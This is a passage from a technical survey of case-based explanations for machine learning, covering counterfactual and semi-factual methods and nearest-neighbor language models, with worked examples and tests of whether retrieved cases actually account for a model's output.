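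In arrangement 2, the query could move all the way to the dog at 0.6 and three of its five nearest cases would still be cats. The nearest unlike neighbor is a real example of the other class, but the vote may change before the query reaches it, or may not change even when the query gets there. The nearest unlike neighbor can also be the nearest case overall. With $k = 3$, the model outputs dog, and that neighbor is the cat at 0.5.

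### Why stored cases rarely differ in only one or two features

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features. They chose this limit because people learn unfamiliar categories more easily from examples that differ in a single feature, but they acknowledge that nobody had tested this preference for small differences in counterfactual explanations. They then compared every pair of cases with different labels in 20 widely used datasets. Fewer than 1% of the pairs met the standard in 19 of the datasets, and 1.5% met it in the other, which covered blood-alcohol levels.

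This is partly because they required exact matches, so two people who weigh 80.0 and 80.1 kg counted as differing in weight. But the share remained very low when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal.

A low share of good pairs can still be enough, however, because a query needs only one good counterfactual. The more useful figure is therefore the share of cases that have a good counterfactual, which Keane and Smyth call explanatory coverage. The blood-alcohol dataset has 9,291 cases and about 19 million pairs. If 1.5% of the pairs are good, the average case belongs to about 60 of them, though they may be very unevenly spread. In the Abalone dataset, almost no pairs qualified under exact matching, but with a small tolerance just over 20% of cases had a good counterfactual.

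The usual alternative is to invent a counterfactual. A program searches for an altered input $x'$ that stays close to the query $x$ and brings the model's output $f(x')$ to the desired outcome $y'$, by minimizing

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this formula keeps $x'$ realistic. It may advise a loan applicant to earn a million dollars.

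Keane and Smyth's method adapts pairs of cases that already form good counterfactuals. Suppose a woman is over the limit and no stored case under the limit differs from her in two features or fewer. The program finds the pair whose "over" member is most similar to her, then replaces her values for the features that differ within that pair with the "under" member's values. Her other features stay the same.

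| | Weight | Hours | Meal | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 70 kg | 2 | snack | 7 | over |
| Stored pair, first member | 76 kg | 2 | snack | 7 | over |
| Stored pair, second member | 76 kg | 3 | snack | 6 | under |
| New case | 70 kg | 3 | snack | 6 | the network decides |

If the network labels the new case "under", the program shows her the case. If not, the program tries the hours and units of her nearest neighbors among the "under" cases in turn until the label changes.

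On average across five datasets, about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual in the store. Copying from the nearest pair raised this share to just over 40%, and trying further neighbors raised it to just under 94%. On a wine dataset, it rose from 6% to almost 90%. The copied counterfactuals were on average about 1.2 times as far from the query as the naturally occurring ones, and the adapted ones about 1.1 times. When the program could choose the closer of the two, the result was nearer to the query than the natural baseline on all five datasets.

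For coverage, a case counts as explained if changing at most two features changes the network's label. Coverage doesn't measure whether the new case is realistic or useful, and Keane and Smyth left user trials to later work. They expect plausible results because every value comes from a real case, but the combination of values may never occur.

### PIECE

Copying features works for tables, but photographs don't have columns such as "hours" to copy. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, therefore change the features that an image network has learned and then produce an image to match. When people hear that a man died in a crash on an unusual route home, they tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route. Based on this habit, their method, PIECE, replaces unusual features with normal ones.

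PIECE first chooses a class to contrast with the network's prediction. When the network is wrong, this is the true label, so for an 8 that the network has labeled 3, the contrast class is 8. When the network is right, PIECE pushes the image away from its predicted class and uses the first other class it reaches.

It then looks at the layer just before the network's final output and asks how unusual each of the image's feature values would be for an 8. Many features are exactly zero in some images and positive in others, so PIECE models each one in two parts:

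$$p(x_i) = (1 - \theta_i)\,\delta(x_i) + \theta_i f_i(x_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the share of training images in which feature $i$ is active, counting only images the network labels 8. The term $\delta(x_i)$ is 1 when the feature is zero and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ describes the feature's positive values. A feature is exceptional if its value has a probability below 5%. For example, if a feature is active in 98% of eights and zero in this image, the zero has a probability of 2%. Values can also be exceptionally high or low, or positive when they are normally zero.

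When the target label is 8, PIECE takes the features that would be exceptional in an 8 and changes them to their expected values, starting with the least probable. It changes a feature only if doing so moves the network toward the label 8. Changing all the features that meet this condition gives a counterfactual, and stopping just before the label changes gives a semi-factual.

The last step turns the altered features $x'$ into a picture with a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ has learned to produce realistic images from lists of random numbers. If $C$ is the part of the classifier that computes the features, PIECE searches for

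$$z' = \arg\min_z \lVert C(G(z)) - x' \rVert^2$$

and displays $G(z')$.

Kenny and Keane tested the counterfactuals on 163 handwritten digits, including all 41 that the network had misclassified, and 60 CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared PIECE with four other methods on the digits and two on the photographs. They measured the network's average confidence over 1,000 runs with random neurons switched off, and the distance from the generated image's features to those of the nearest training image. They also trained a nearest-neighbor classifier on the generated digits and reported its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy obtained with real training digits.

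| Measure | PIECE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, digits | 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Confidence, photographs | 0.96 | 0.45 and 0.61 |
| Distance to training data, digits | 0.41 | 0.99 to 1.03 |
| Distance to training data, photographs | 1.17 | 1.48 and 1.50 |
| Accuracy as training data, digits | 69% | 35% to 44% |

PIECE also did best on a fourth measure, based on how well networks trained on each class reconstructed the images, but its advantage was not significant on photographs.

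The comparison favors PIECE in two ways. Two of the rival methods stop as soon as the label changes, so they should produce confidence near 0.5, while PIECE continues until it has changed every exceptional feature that helps. PIECE also replaces unusual values with typical ones, so it is likely to end up near the training data. Its images may well look more like real eights, but they do not show the smallest change that would have corrected the network.

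For semi-factuals, Kenny and Keane measured how much each method could change the pixels in 60 images of digits without changing the label. PIECE made significantly larger changes than the other two methods that could produce semi-factuals, but these larger changes made the images less plausible on some measures. Neither experiment involved users.

### Choosing a semi-factual

Most semi-factual methods, like PIECE, look for a large change that does not change the outcome. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, reviewed these methods and compared five that retrieve stored cases, including the three versions of KLEOR. Another, by Nugent and colleagues, fits a simple model to the cases around the query and picks the neighbor that this model places closest to the decision boundary.

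The fifth was their own baseline, called Most Distant Neighbor. For a chosen feature $f$, it scores each stored case $x$ with the same outcome as the query $q$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\text{number of matching features}}{\text{number of features}} + \frac{|q_f - x_f|}{\text{largest such difference}}$$

The program repeats this for every feature, separately for higher and lower values, and shows the case with the highest score. Suppose it is explaining the man's result using hours. One stored man was over the limit after drinking for 1.25 hours, and matches him on everything else. Another, also over the limit, weighs the same but drank 10 units in 3 hours after a snack. If 3 hours is the longest time on record, the scores are 0.8 + 0.125 = 0.925 and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The program therefore shows the second case, but it is poor evidence that taking longer would have made no difference, because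 that man drank four more units.

The results on seven tabular datasets reflect this weakness. Most Distant Neighbor came first on three of six measures. All three rewarded distance from the query, and one was the method's own scoring formula. On three datasets, every case it chose differed from the query in at least three features. Aryal and Keane judged the local method of Nugent and colleagues a solid alternative, as it chose cases that were almost as far from the query but differed from it in fewer features.

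*Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) examined whether semi-factual methods do better when they use a counterfactual as a guide, as KLEOR and PIECE do, and concluded that this was not the deciding factor.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, present a method for explaining why such a large change has no effect. In their example, a bank approves a \$20,000 loan for a man with a credit score of 550. With a standard semi-factual, he learns that he could have borrowed \$65,000. Their method adds that his credit score made this possible. It increases the loan in steps and estimates how much each feature contributes to approval at each step. As the loan grows, the loan amount contributes less and the credit score contributes more, although the score stays at 550.

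Aryal and Keane found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 semi-factuals, the best that eight existing methods had produced on seven datasets. Most of these semi-factuals were generated instances rather than stored cases.

### What users made of the contrasts

Psychologists studied "if only" and "even if" long before researchers in explainable AI did. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne, which Aryal and Keane describe in their 2023 review, people read about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. They saw his choice as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine if only he had chosen something else, and as less of one when they read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split.

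Semi-factuals can therefore make an outcome seem inevitable. Kenny and Keane regard this as useful for convincing people that a classifier is correct, but the effect could be just as strong when the classifier is wrong. Aryal and Keane warn that misleading semi-factuals could be misused this way.

Few tests have involved users. Nugent and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with, and more confident in, semi-factual cases than ordinary nearest neighbors. Halfway through one of their tests, Doyle and colleagues had to redefine a useful difference to match what users found convincing. In 2026, Aryal and Keane reported that people preferred explanations that named the hidden feature, such as the credit score, to plain semi-factuals. These tests measured satisfaction or preference, which can rise without people getting better at spotting errors.

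Counterfactuals have had mixed results. The largest study, by Cai and colleagues, had 1,150 participants on a website where a program guesses what people draw. According to *EUCA* (2021), people who saw similar drawings felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Drawings from other classes did not always improve these ratings, partly because they exposed the program's limitations. This fits the lower ratings that Gates and colleagues got with opposing cases.

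*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested counterfactuals in a study of loan decisions. People who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.039), and the explanation itself less well than people who saw which features mattered (p = 0.015). Understanding of the loan's attributes did not differ between the groups. Six participants still described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read.

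### Which explanations a computer can find exactly

The methods so far search for a good contrast but don't guarantee the best one. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) asked when a program can find the best contrast in reasonable time for a two-class nearest-neighbor vote with an odd $k$. They argue that a list of neighbors is a poor explanation when each neighbor has hundreds of features, and that users also need to know which features of the query matter.

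They studied two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual is an input that is as close to the query as possible but has a different label. A sufficient reason is a set of the query's features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take. Suppose inputs have three yes-or-no features, the positive cases are 011, 101 and 111, and the other five combinations are negative. The query 000 is negative. Its third feature is a sufficient reason, because every positive case has a 1 there. Its first two features together are another. Both sets are minimal, meaning that neither works with a feature removed, but the third feature alone is the smallest sufficient reason.

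In the table, "tractable" means that some method's computing time grows as a fixed power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

| Task | Euclidean distance | Boscovich distance | Yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | tractable | hard | hard |
| A minimal sufficient reason, $k = 1$ | tractable | tractable | tractable |
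| A minimal sufficient reason, $k \geq 3$ | tractable | hard | hard |
| The smallest sufficient reason | hard | hard | hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because of its geometry. The points that are at least as close to case $a$ as to case $c$ all lie on one side of a flat boundary:

$$(a - c)\cdot x \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a - c)\cdot(a + c)$$

The region where the vote gives a particular label is therefore a collection of flat-sided blocks. A program can use standard optimization to find the point in each block that is closest to the query, then keep the closest of these points. With Boscovich distance the boundaries bend, so this method doesn't work.

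Even the tractable cases can be impractical, because the number of blocks grows very quickly with $k$. With 500 cases in each class and $k = 1$, the program has to check at most 500 blocks. With $k = 5$, it may have to check about 2.6 trillion, one for every choice of three cases from the winning class and up to two from the other. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for counterfactuals, such growth is probably unavoidable. Deep k-nearest neighbors uses a vote with $k = 75$, which would produce far too many blocks for this method to check.

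A hard problem may still be manageable at moderate sizes. They report finding explanations for $k = 1$ in under two minutes on a laptop, with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, even for some of the hard tasks. In one example, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels changed the classifier's label from 4 to 9.

These results apply to the features the model uses to measure distance. When a model compares handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the answer is a set of pixels that a person can see. In a neural model, the answer is a set of positions in an embedding, and the closest counterfactual is a vector that may not correspond to any real image. A developer would still need something like PIECE's generator to display it as an image.

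### Real cases and generated ones

Stored and generated cases support different claims. Case A's result came from a breathalyzer, so it is evidence about actual alcohol levels as well as about the program. The generated case, a man who drank for an hour and a half, has only the network's predicted label. If that label is wrong, "you would have been under the limit" is still an accurate description of the program's output, but it is dangerous advice to a driver.

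The generated case is often better for answering a question about the network, because a developer can keep every other feature fixed and run the case through the network to confirm that the label changes. Case A was a different person, whose result may have depended on an unrecorded factor. His recorded label may also differ from the network's prediction for him, in which case he does not show a contrast in the network's behavior. In a twin system, the developer should check for this mismatch before displaying an unlike neighbor.

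Altering features can be combined with retrieving a real case. According to Keane and colleagues, an earlier version of PIECE altered the features in the same way as the later one but had no image generator, and instead showed the training image closest to the result. The user saw a real image, but its features only approximated the altered ones, so it could differ from the query in ways unrelated to the explanation.

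Neither an unlike neighbor nor a generated counterfactual shows which stored cases produced the prediction. In a five-case vote for cat, the dog at 0.6 is one of the five, but its vote counts against the prediction. A generated case has no vote. Confirming that it changes the label tests only how the model responds to a different input.

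## Language models that retrieve stored contexts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A nearest-neighbor language model blends these probabilities with others computed from similar stored passages, so a developer can list the passages that contributed to a token's probability and calculate how much each one added.

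### From a stored text to a probability

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added retrieval to a trained language model without changing its parameters. They ran the model once over a collection of text. At every position $i$, they saved the vector $k_i$ that the model computed for the preceding words, called the context, and the token $v_i$ that came next. Each pair is a case, with the context as the stored example and the next token as its label. WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, therefore yields 103 million cases.

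To predict the next token of a new text, the program computes a vector $q$ for its context and retrieves the set $\mathcal{N}$ of the 1,024 cases with the nearest vectors. It then takes Card and colleagues' weighted vote, with tokens as the classes and only the retrieved cases taking part:

$$p_{\text{ret}}(y) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\; w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,\,k_i)}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(q,\,k_j)}}$$

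Here $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance. A token $y$ that followed none of the retrieved contexts gets a probability of zero. The last step mixes the vote with the network's own probability:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{ret}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{net}}(y)$$

Khandelwal and colleagues chose the mixing weight $\lambda$ on held-out text. The best value for WikiText-103 was 0.25.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Retrieval reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, and adding a second store with the earlier words of the test document reduced it to 15.79. That was a record in 2019. The network had 247 million parameters, which is tiny by current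 standards.

Retrieval from a large store could replace training on more text. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had 15.17. When the first network retrieved from those 3 billion tokens without training on them, its perplexity was 13.73.

### How much of a probability the cases supply

Because the mixture is a sum, the share of a token's probability that comes from the retrieved cases is

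$$\text{share}(y) = \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{ret}}(y)}{\lambda\, p_{\text{ret}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{net}}(y)}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the network gives a token a probability of 0.10, and the retrieved cases give it 0.60. The mixture is 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225, two thirds of which comes from the cases. For another token, the network gives 0.80 and the cases give 0, so the mixture is 0.60 and comes entirely from the network. The table adds two real predictions from Khandelwal and colleagues' paper, with the last two columns calculated from their probabilities.

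| Next token | Network | Retrieval | Mixture | Share from cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented example | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 67% |
| Second invented example | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| "development" | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.34 | 73% |
| "Carmen" | 0.167 | 0.624 | 0.28 | 55% |

The same calculation gives a single case's contribution, $\lambda w_i$. In an article about a New Zealand rugby team and its impact on the sport, the next word was "development". One stored sentence, about the impact of the team's captain, had a weight of 0.998, so it contributed nearly all of the 73%.

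In the "Carmen" example, the text was about a singer's first role in an opera by Bizet, and the support was more scattered. Khandelwal and colleagues list three of the retrieved contexts. Two continued with "Carmen", with weights of 0.356 and 0.069, and together supplied about 38% of its final probability. The third continued with "opera" and counted against "Carmen". Unlisted contexts supplied another 18%, and the network supplied the rest. A listed context therefore explains only its own share of the probability.

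The share also differs from the effect of retrieval, which is the change from the network's probability to the mixture:

$$p(y) - p_{\text{net}}(y) = \lambda\,\big(p_{\text{ret}}(y) - p_{\text{net}}(y)\big)$$

In the first invented example, retrieval raised the probability by 0.125, slightly less than the 0.15 that the cases contributed. In the second, the cases contributed nothing because they supported other tokens, and retrieval lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.60.

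The retrieved cases often can't change which token ranks first. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, they contribute at most 0.25 to a rival token's probability, even if they all support it, while the network's top token keeps three quarters of its probability. If the network's top token leads every other token by more than 1/3 in probability, it stays first whatever the program retrieves. In the second example, the network gives its top token 0.80, so it leads by at least 0.60. A list of neighbors beside that word would look like an explanation of the choice, even though they could not have changed it.

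Each calculation covers the choice of a single token. That token then becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a stored passage that changed the choice of one word can influence the rest of the paragraph without appearing in any later share. The share also excludes what the network learned from the same passage during training.

### Why retrieving the training text helps

In the main experiment, the store contained only the network's own training text, so retrieval added no new information. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that a network is better at recognizing similar contexts than at predicting what follows them, and that the store keeps rare facts that the parameters do not. They also tested whether memorization alone was enough by training a second network until it could predict every token of the training text. Mixing its predictions with the original network's improved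 perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for retrieval.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, investigated why retrieval helps by replacing one component at a time. Retrieval lowered their network's perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1. They noticed that the network's last step is also a kind of similarity search. It compares the context's vector with one learned vector for each token, whereas the retrieval store holds about 5,000 vectors per token on average. The network searches with the output of its last layer, while retrieval uses a vector from partway through that layer.

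They then discarded the store and trained one extra vector per token to work with the vector from partway through the layer. Mixing the resulting predictions with the network's own gave a perplexity of 20.35, which they count as 55% of the gain from retrieval. Because this version contains no cases, about half of the average improvement seems to come from using the network's internal state in a second way, and lower perplexity is not evidence that particular passages were responsible.

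Approximate search also helped. The store holds 150 million vectors, so the program compresses them and searches only some regions. Xu and colleagues got a lower perplexity with approximate neighbors and distances (19.17) than with exact ones (19.74). They suggest that the imprecision keeps the vote from fitting the training text too closely.

Part of the difference came from temperature, a constant $\tau$ that divides every distance before the program computes the weights. If two retrieved cases are at distances 1 and 3, the nearer one gets 88% of the weight when $\tau$ is 1 and 55% when it is 10. With the full store and a well-chosen temperature, exact distances did better than approximate ones, as Khandelwal and colleagues had also found, but approximate neighbors did slightly better than the true nearest neighbors.

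To explain a prediction, a developer must therefore show the cases the approximate search returned and the weights the program gave them. A more exact search run later could find contexts that are closer to the query but did not contribute to the prediction.

### Close matches and rare words

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) sorted predictions by how similar the nearest stored context was to the query. Retrieval helped most where the match was closest, and many of these matches were nearly verbatim. When the researchers removed stored passages that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text, perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 16.12 to 18.05, a loss of about three quarters of the gain from retrieval.

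Novels repeat one another less than encyclopedia articles do, and the same removal reduced the gain on novels by only about 15%. Some of the remaining matches shared just a turn of phrase. The top match for a sentence by Thoreau about floating down a "historic stream" was a passage about a voyage up a "historic French" river. The first context that continued with "stream" ranked 42nd, so a display of the top five would have left it out.

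Drozdov and colleagues used their finding to vary the mixing weight between predictions. They divided the predictions into 32 groups by the similarity of the nearest context and gave each group its own $\lambda$, which reduced perplexity to 15.50. A reader of the explanation then needs to know the weight used for that word. In the first invented example, the cases' share would be 24% with a weight of 0.05 and 90% with a weight of 0.60, but the reader would see the same passages.

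Khandelwal and colleagues had expected the store to help most with rare facts and names. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and a version of WikiText-103 re-split to put more rare tokens in the test text. Retrieval still lowered overall perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68, but the improvement came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the retrieval probability was on average lower than the network's, and the gap was widest for those with fewer than 1,000 occurrences.

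The table gives four of their examples. The last column applies the share formula to the reported probabilities, with their mixing weight of 0.25.

| Token | Occurrences in the store | Network | Retrieval | Share from cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intoxicated" | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 8% |
| "FreeBSD" | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 3% |
| "recommendation" | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 2% |
| "song" | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 29% |

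The search often failed to find rare tokens. When a token occurred fewer than ten times in the store, more than half of the searches returned 1,024 neighbors that included no instance of it. Nishida and colleagues found that the stored contexts of rare tokens are scattered among those of other tokens, and that compression distorts their vectors more than the vectors of other tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues' examples of rare facts were real, but they chose them from cases where retrieval did much better than the network. Retrieved cases therefore tend to contribute least when someone wants a source for an unusual name.

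### Writing longer texts

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, but a model generating its own text has to search with context it produced itself. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested whether the gains in perplexity carried over to generated text, using a small GPT-2 model whose perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with retrieval. Three professional English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia passages. They preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time and the retrieval model's 49%. Automatic measures of quality didn't show a consistent improvement either.

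Retrieval raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%. Perplexity can still fall, as an invented example with five tokens shows. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.10 to 0.225 for two of them and falls from 0.80 to 0.60 for the other three, perplexity drops by 14%, from 2.87 to 2.47. This can happen because, with the retrieval weight $\lambda$ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability, while an unlikely token can gain many times what it had.

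The retrieval vote also became less certain faster than the network's own prediction did as the generated text grew longer. The researchers think the model's own text drifts away from anything in the store. If so, neighbors will tend to be weaker matches late in a long answer than near the beginning.

### Questions that need reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the experiments with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built one store from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from mathematics textbooks. Retrieval often helped a little on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but it usually lowered accuracy on questions that required the model to combine facts or calculate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.8% to 12.1% when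 it used the store built from Wikipedia, news and reviews.

They then tested whether poor retrieval was the cause by building stores from the tasks' own examples, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbors. The table shows Llama 3's accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Network alone | General store | Correct answer always retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 55.8% | 53.8% | 95.6% |
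| Natural Questions (search queries) | 23.6% | 24.0% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 25.1% | 24.5% | 49.9% |

Better retrieval helped, but about half the answers to the last two sets were still wrong. The vote favors tokens that followed similar wording, but those tokens may not be correct in the new context. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model answered Asda instead of Tesco because a stored news report had the words "supermarket giant" just before "Asda". When asked to count eleven musical instruments, it answered 10 after retrieving sentences about passwords and delivery routes that continued with a number.

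These explanations are informative because they show that the contexts that pushed the model toward the wrong answer have nothing to do with musical instruments. Correct answers can have equally bad support. Llama 2 classified a positive review as negative until Geng and colleagues added the mathematics store, and then got it right because some textbook sentences happened to express approval. A faithful list of those contexts would give a user good reason to distrust the correct answer.

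### Copying a passage together with its source

Citing sources token by token is awkward because neighboring words in a sentence may draw on unrelated documents. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEST, a method that copies whole phrases and records where they came from. NEST first retrieves 40 passages with an ordinary text search, then looks for the nearest contexts only within those passages. This avoids storing a vector for every token in the collection.

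NEST sets the mixing weight anew at each step. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the squared distances of the nearest and farthest retrieved contexts. The weight on the network, which corresponds to $1 - \lambda$ above, is

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max} - a}{b}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1. If the distances range from 20 to 100, the network gets about 5% of the weight and retrieval gets 95%. If they range from 95 to 100, no context stands out, and retrieval gets about 1%. The ratio ignores how far away the contexts are overall, so distances from 200 to 1,000 would earn retrieval the same 95%.

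The program chooses a token from the mixture. If retrieval has enough weight, it also proposes the words that follow that token in the stored passage. It accepts each proposed word $w$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(w)}{\gamma\, \max_v p(v)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the mixture and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the test is. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a proposed word with a probability of 0.15 has an even chance when the likeliest word has 0.60. At the first rejection, the program drops the rest of the phrase and goes back to choosing a single token.

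With Llama-2-Chat 70B, NEST improved a measure of factual accuracy in biographies by 21.6%. It also made generation 1.8 times as fast, because it could accept several words at once. Placing retrieved documents in the prompt gave more accurate biographies than NEST did.

A copied phrase can be traced to the exact passage it came from, but it's less clear how far that passage explains why the words appear. The network's probabilities help determine the first token and whether each later one is accepted, so the phrase depends partly on the network too. When several passages support the same first token, NEST continues from the one with the greatest weight. If three passages support a date with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the citation names only the first, which supplied half of the retrieved support. The words between copied phrases have no such source.

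### Documents placed in a prompt

A more widely used form of retrieval adds documents to the prompt alongside the user's question. The documents and the question pass through the same layers, and each part of the text can affect how the network processes the rest. The final probability of a token has no separate term for any document, so there are no votes to add up or shares to calculate for each one.

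When a document contains the answer, the model may have taken the answer from it, or may have produced the answer from its parameters and would have done so without the document. A citation written by the model is also generated text, not a record of how the model computed the answer. Li and colleagues note that this approach "does not reliably guarantee faithful attribution".

Documents in a prompt can influence a model's answer. Adding documents seemed to make Llama 2's answers worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Li and colleagues attributed this to passages about subjects such as astrology and myths. To find out whether a particular document affected a particular answer, though, a developer would have to remove or alter the document and run the model again.

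Li and colleagues also combined NEST with passages placed in the prompt. The formula still gives the share of the retrieved contexts here, but it understates the influence of retrieval because the passages in the prompt change both the network's own probabilities and the vector that the program uses for its search.

### Training a network to imitate retrieval

Nearest-neighbor language models take a lot of computing resources to run. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Memory Decoder* that a store for WikiText-103 takes nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2 model. They instead do all the searching in advance and train a small network to reproduce the results.

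They build a store as usual, then use every context in the training text as a query and save the retrieval probabilities that come back. They exclude the context's own entry, which would otherwise give away the answer. The small network, the Memory Decoder, learns to match the saved probabilities and to predict the actual next token $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ret}} \,\|\, p_{\text{mem}}\big) - (1 - \beta) \log p_{\text{mem}}(y)$$

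The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the small network's probabilities are from the saved ones, and $\beta$ is 0.5. When the system is in use, the small network takes the place of the store in the mixture:

$$p(y) = \alpha\, p_{\text{mem}}(y) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{net}}(y)$$

A single Memory Decoder with 124 million parameters improved GPT-2 models of every size. The table gives perplexities on WikiText-103.

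| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| With a store and retrieval | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| With the Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |
| Further training of the whole network | 14.76 | 10.16 |

In a separate speed test, a model took 2.17 times as long with retrieval as it did alone, and 1.28 times as long with the Memory Decoder. The Memory Decoder also predicted better than the retrieval it was trained to imitate, perhaps partly because it also learned to predict the actual next token. Its training targets came from GPT-2 XL's vectors, which may have helped the small model in particular.

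After this process, a prediction can no longer be traced to particular stored cases. The saved probabilities might give "development" 60% without recording which passages contributed to that figure, and training then blends millions of such targets into one set of parameters. A developer can still calculate how much of a token's probability comes from the Memory Decoder, but this measures the contribution of a second network, not of individual passages. Someone who kept the original store could search it afterwards and show the nearest contexts beside the output, but that arrangement would be a twin system.

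Later work has trained larger networks to imitate retrieval. *MLP Memory* (2025) describes a billion-parameter network of about 4 gigabytes that replaces a 40-terabyte store of 5 billion tokens. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) also uses retrieval only to produce training targets, and the finished memory takes no retrieved text as input. Removing a passage from the store after training would therefore not change the output.

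## Tests of whether retrieved cases are the reason for an output

One can test whether particular cases are the reason for an output in three ways: delete a case and check the output, repeat the decision with only the displayed cases, or train the model again without a case. Deleting a passage from the store of a nearest-neighbor language model may change the next word it predicts, but it can't change the prediction of a Memory Decoder, because the finished network no longer uses the store.

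Let $f(\theta, S)$ be the output for a query from a network with parameters $\theta$ and a store of cases $S$. Let $R$ be the displayed cases, $S_{-i}$ the store without case $i$, and $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters learned by training without case $i$. Each test compares $f(\theta, S)$ with another output.

| Test | Compare with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | $f(\theta, R)$ | Do the displayed cases alone reproduce the output? |
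| Store deletion | $f(\theta, S_{-i})$ | Does the output change when the case leaves the store? |
| Retraining without a case | $f(\theta_{-i}, S_{-i})$ | Does the output change if the network never learned from the case either? |

### Replay and deletion on the six cases

Rerunning the vote on only the three nearest of the six cases gives dog. Showing those three cases therefore passes the test for the three-case vote but fails it for the five-case vote and the weighted vote over all six, which both gave cat. Showing five cases reproduces the label for both of those votes, although the weighted vote then gives cat 52.4% instead of 50.5%.

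Card and colleagues ran this kind of replay test by measuring how often the nearest cases gave the same label as the full model. However, a display can pass too easily. If the screen shows only the three cats, the replay gives the same label as the weighted vote, but with a probability of 100%. A stricter test would use a rule fixed in advance to choose the displayed cases, and would compare probabilities as well as labels.

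The next table shows the model's answer after deleting each case from the store. Bold type marks a change.

| Deleted case | $k = 1$ (was cat) | $k = 3$ (was dog) | $k = 5$ (was cat) | Weighted vote (was cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0.5 | **dog** | dog | **dog** | **dog** |
| Dog at 0.6 | cat | **cat** | cat | cat |
| Dog at 0.7 | cat | **cat** | cat | cat |
| Cat at 1.0 | cat | dog | **dog** | **dog** |
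| Cat at 1.1 | cat | dog | **dog** | **dog** |
| Dog at 1.5 | cat | dog | cat | cat |

Deleting the nearest cat flips the five-case vote because the dog at 1.5 moves into the top five. It doesn't flip the three-case vote, because the cat at 1.0 replaces it and dog still wins two to one. The effect of a deletion therefore depends partly on which case replaces the deleted one, and a display of the original neighbors doesn't show that case.

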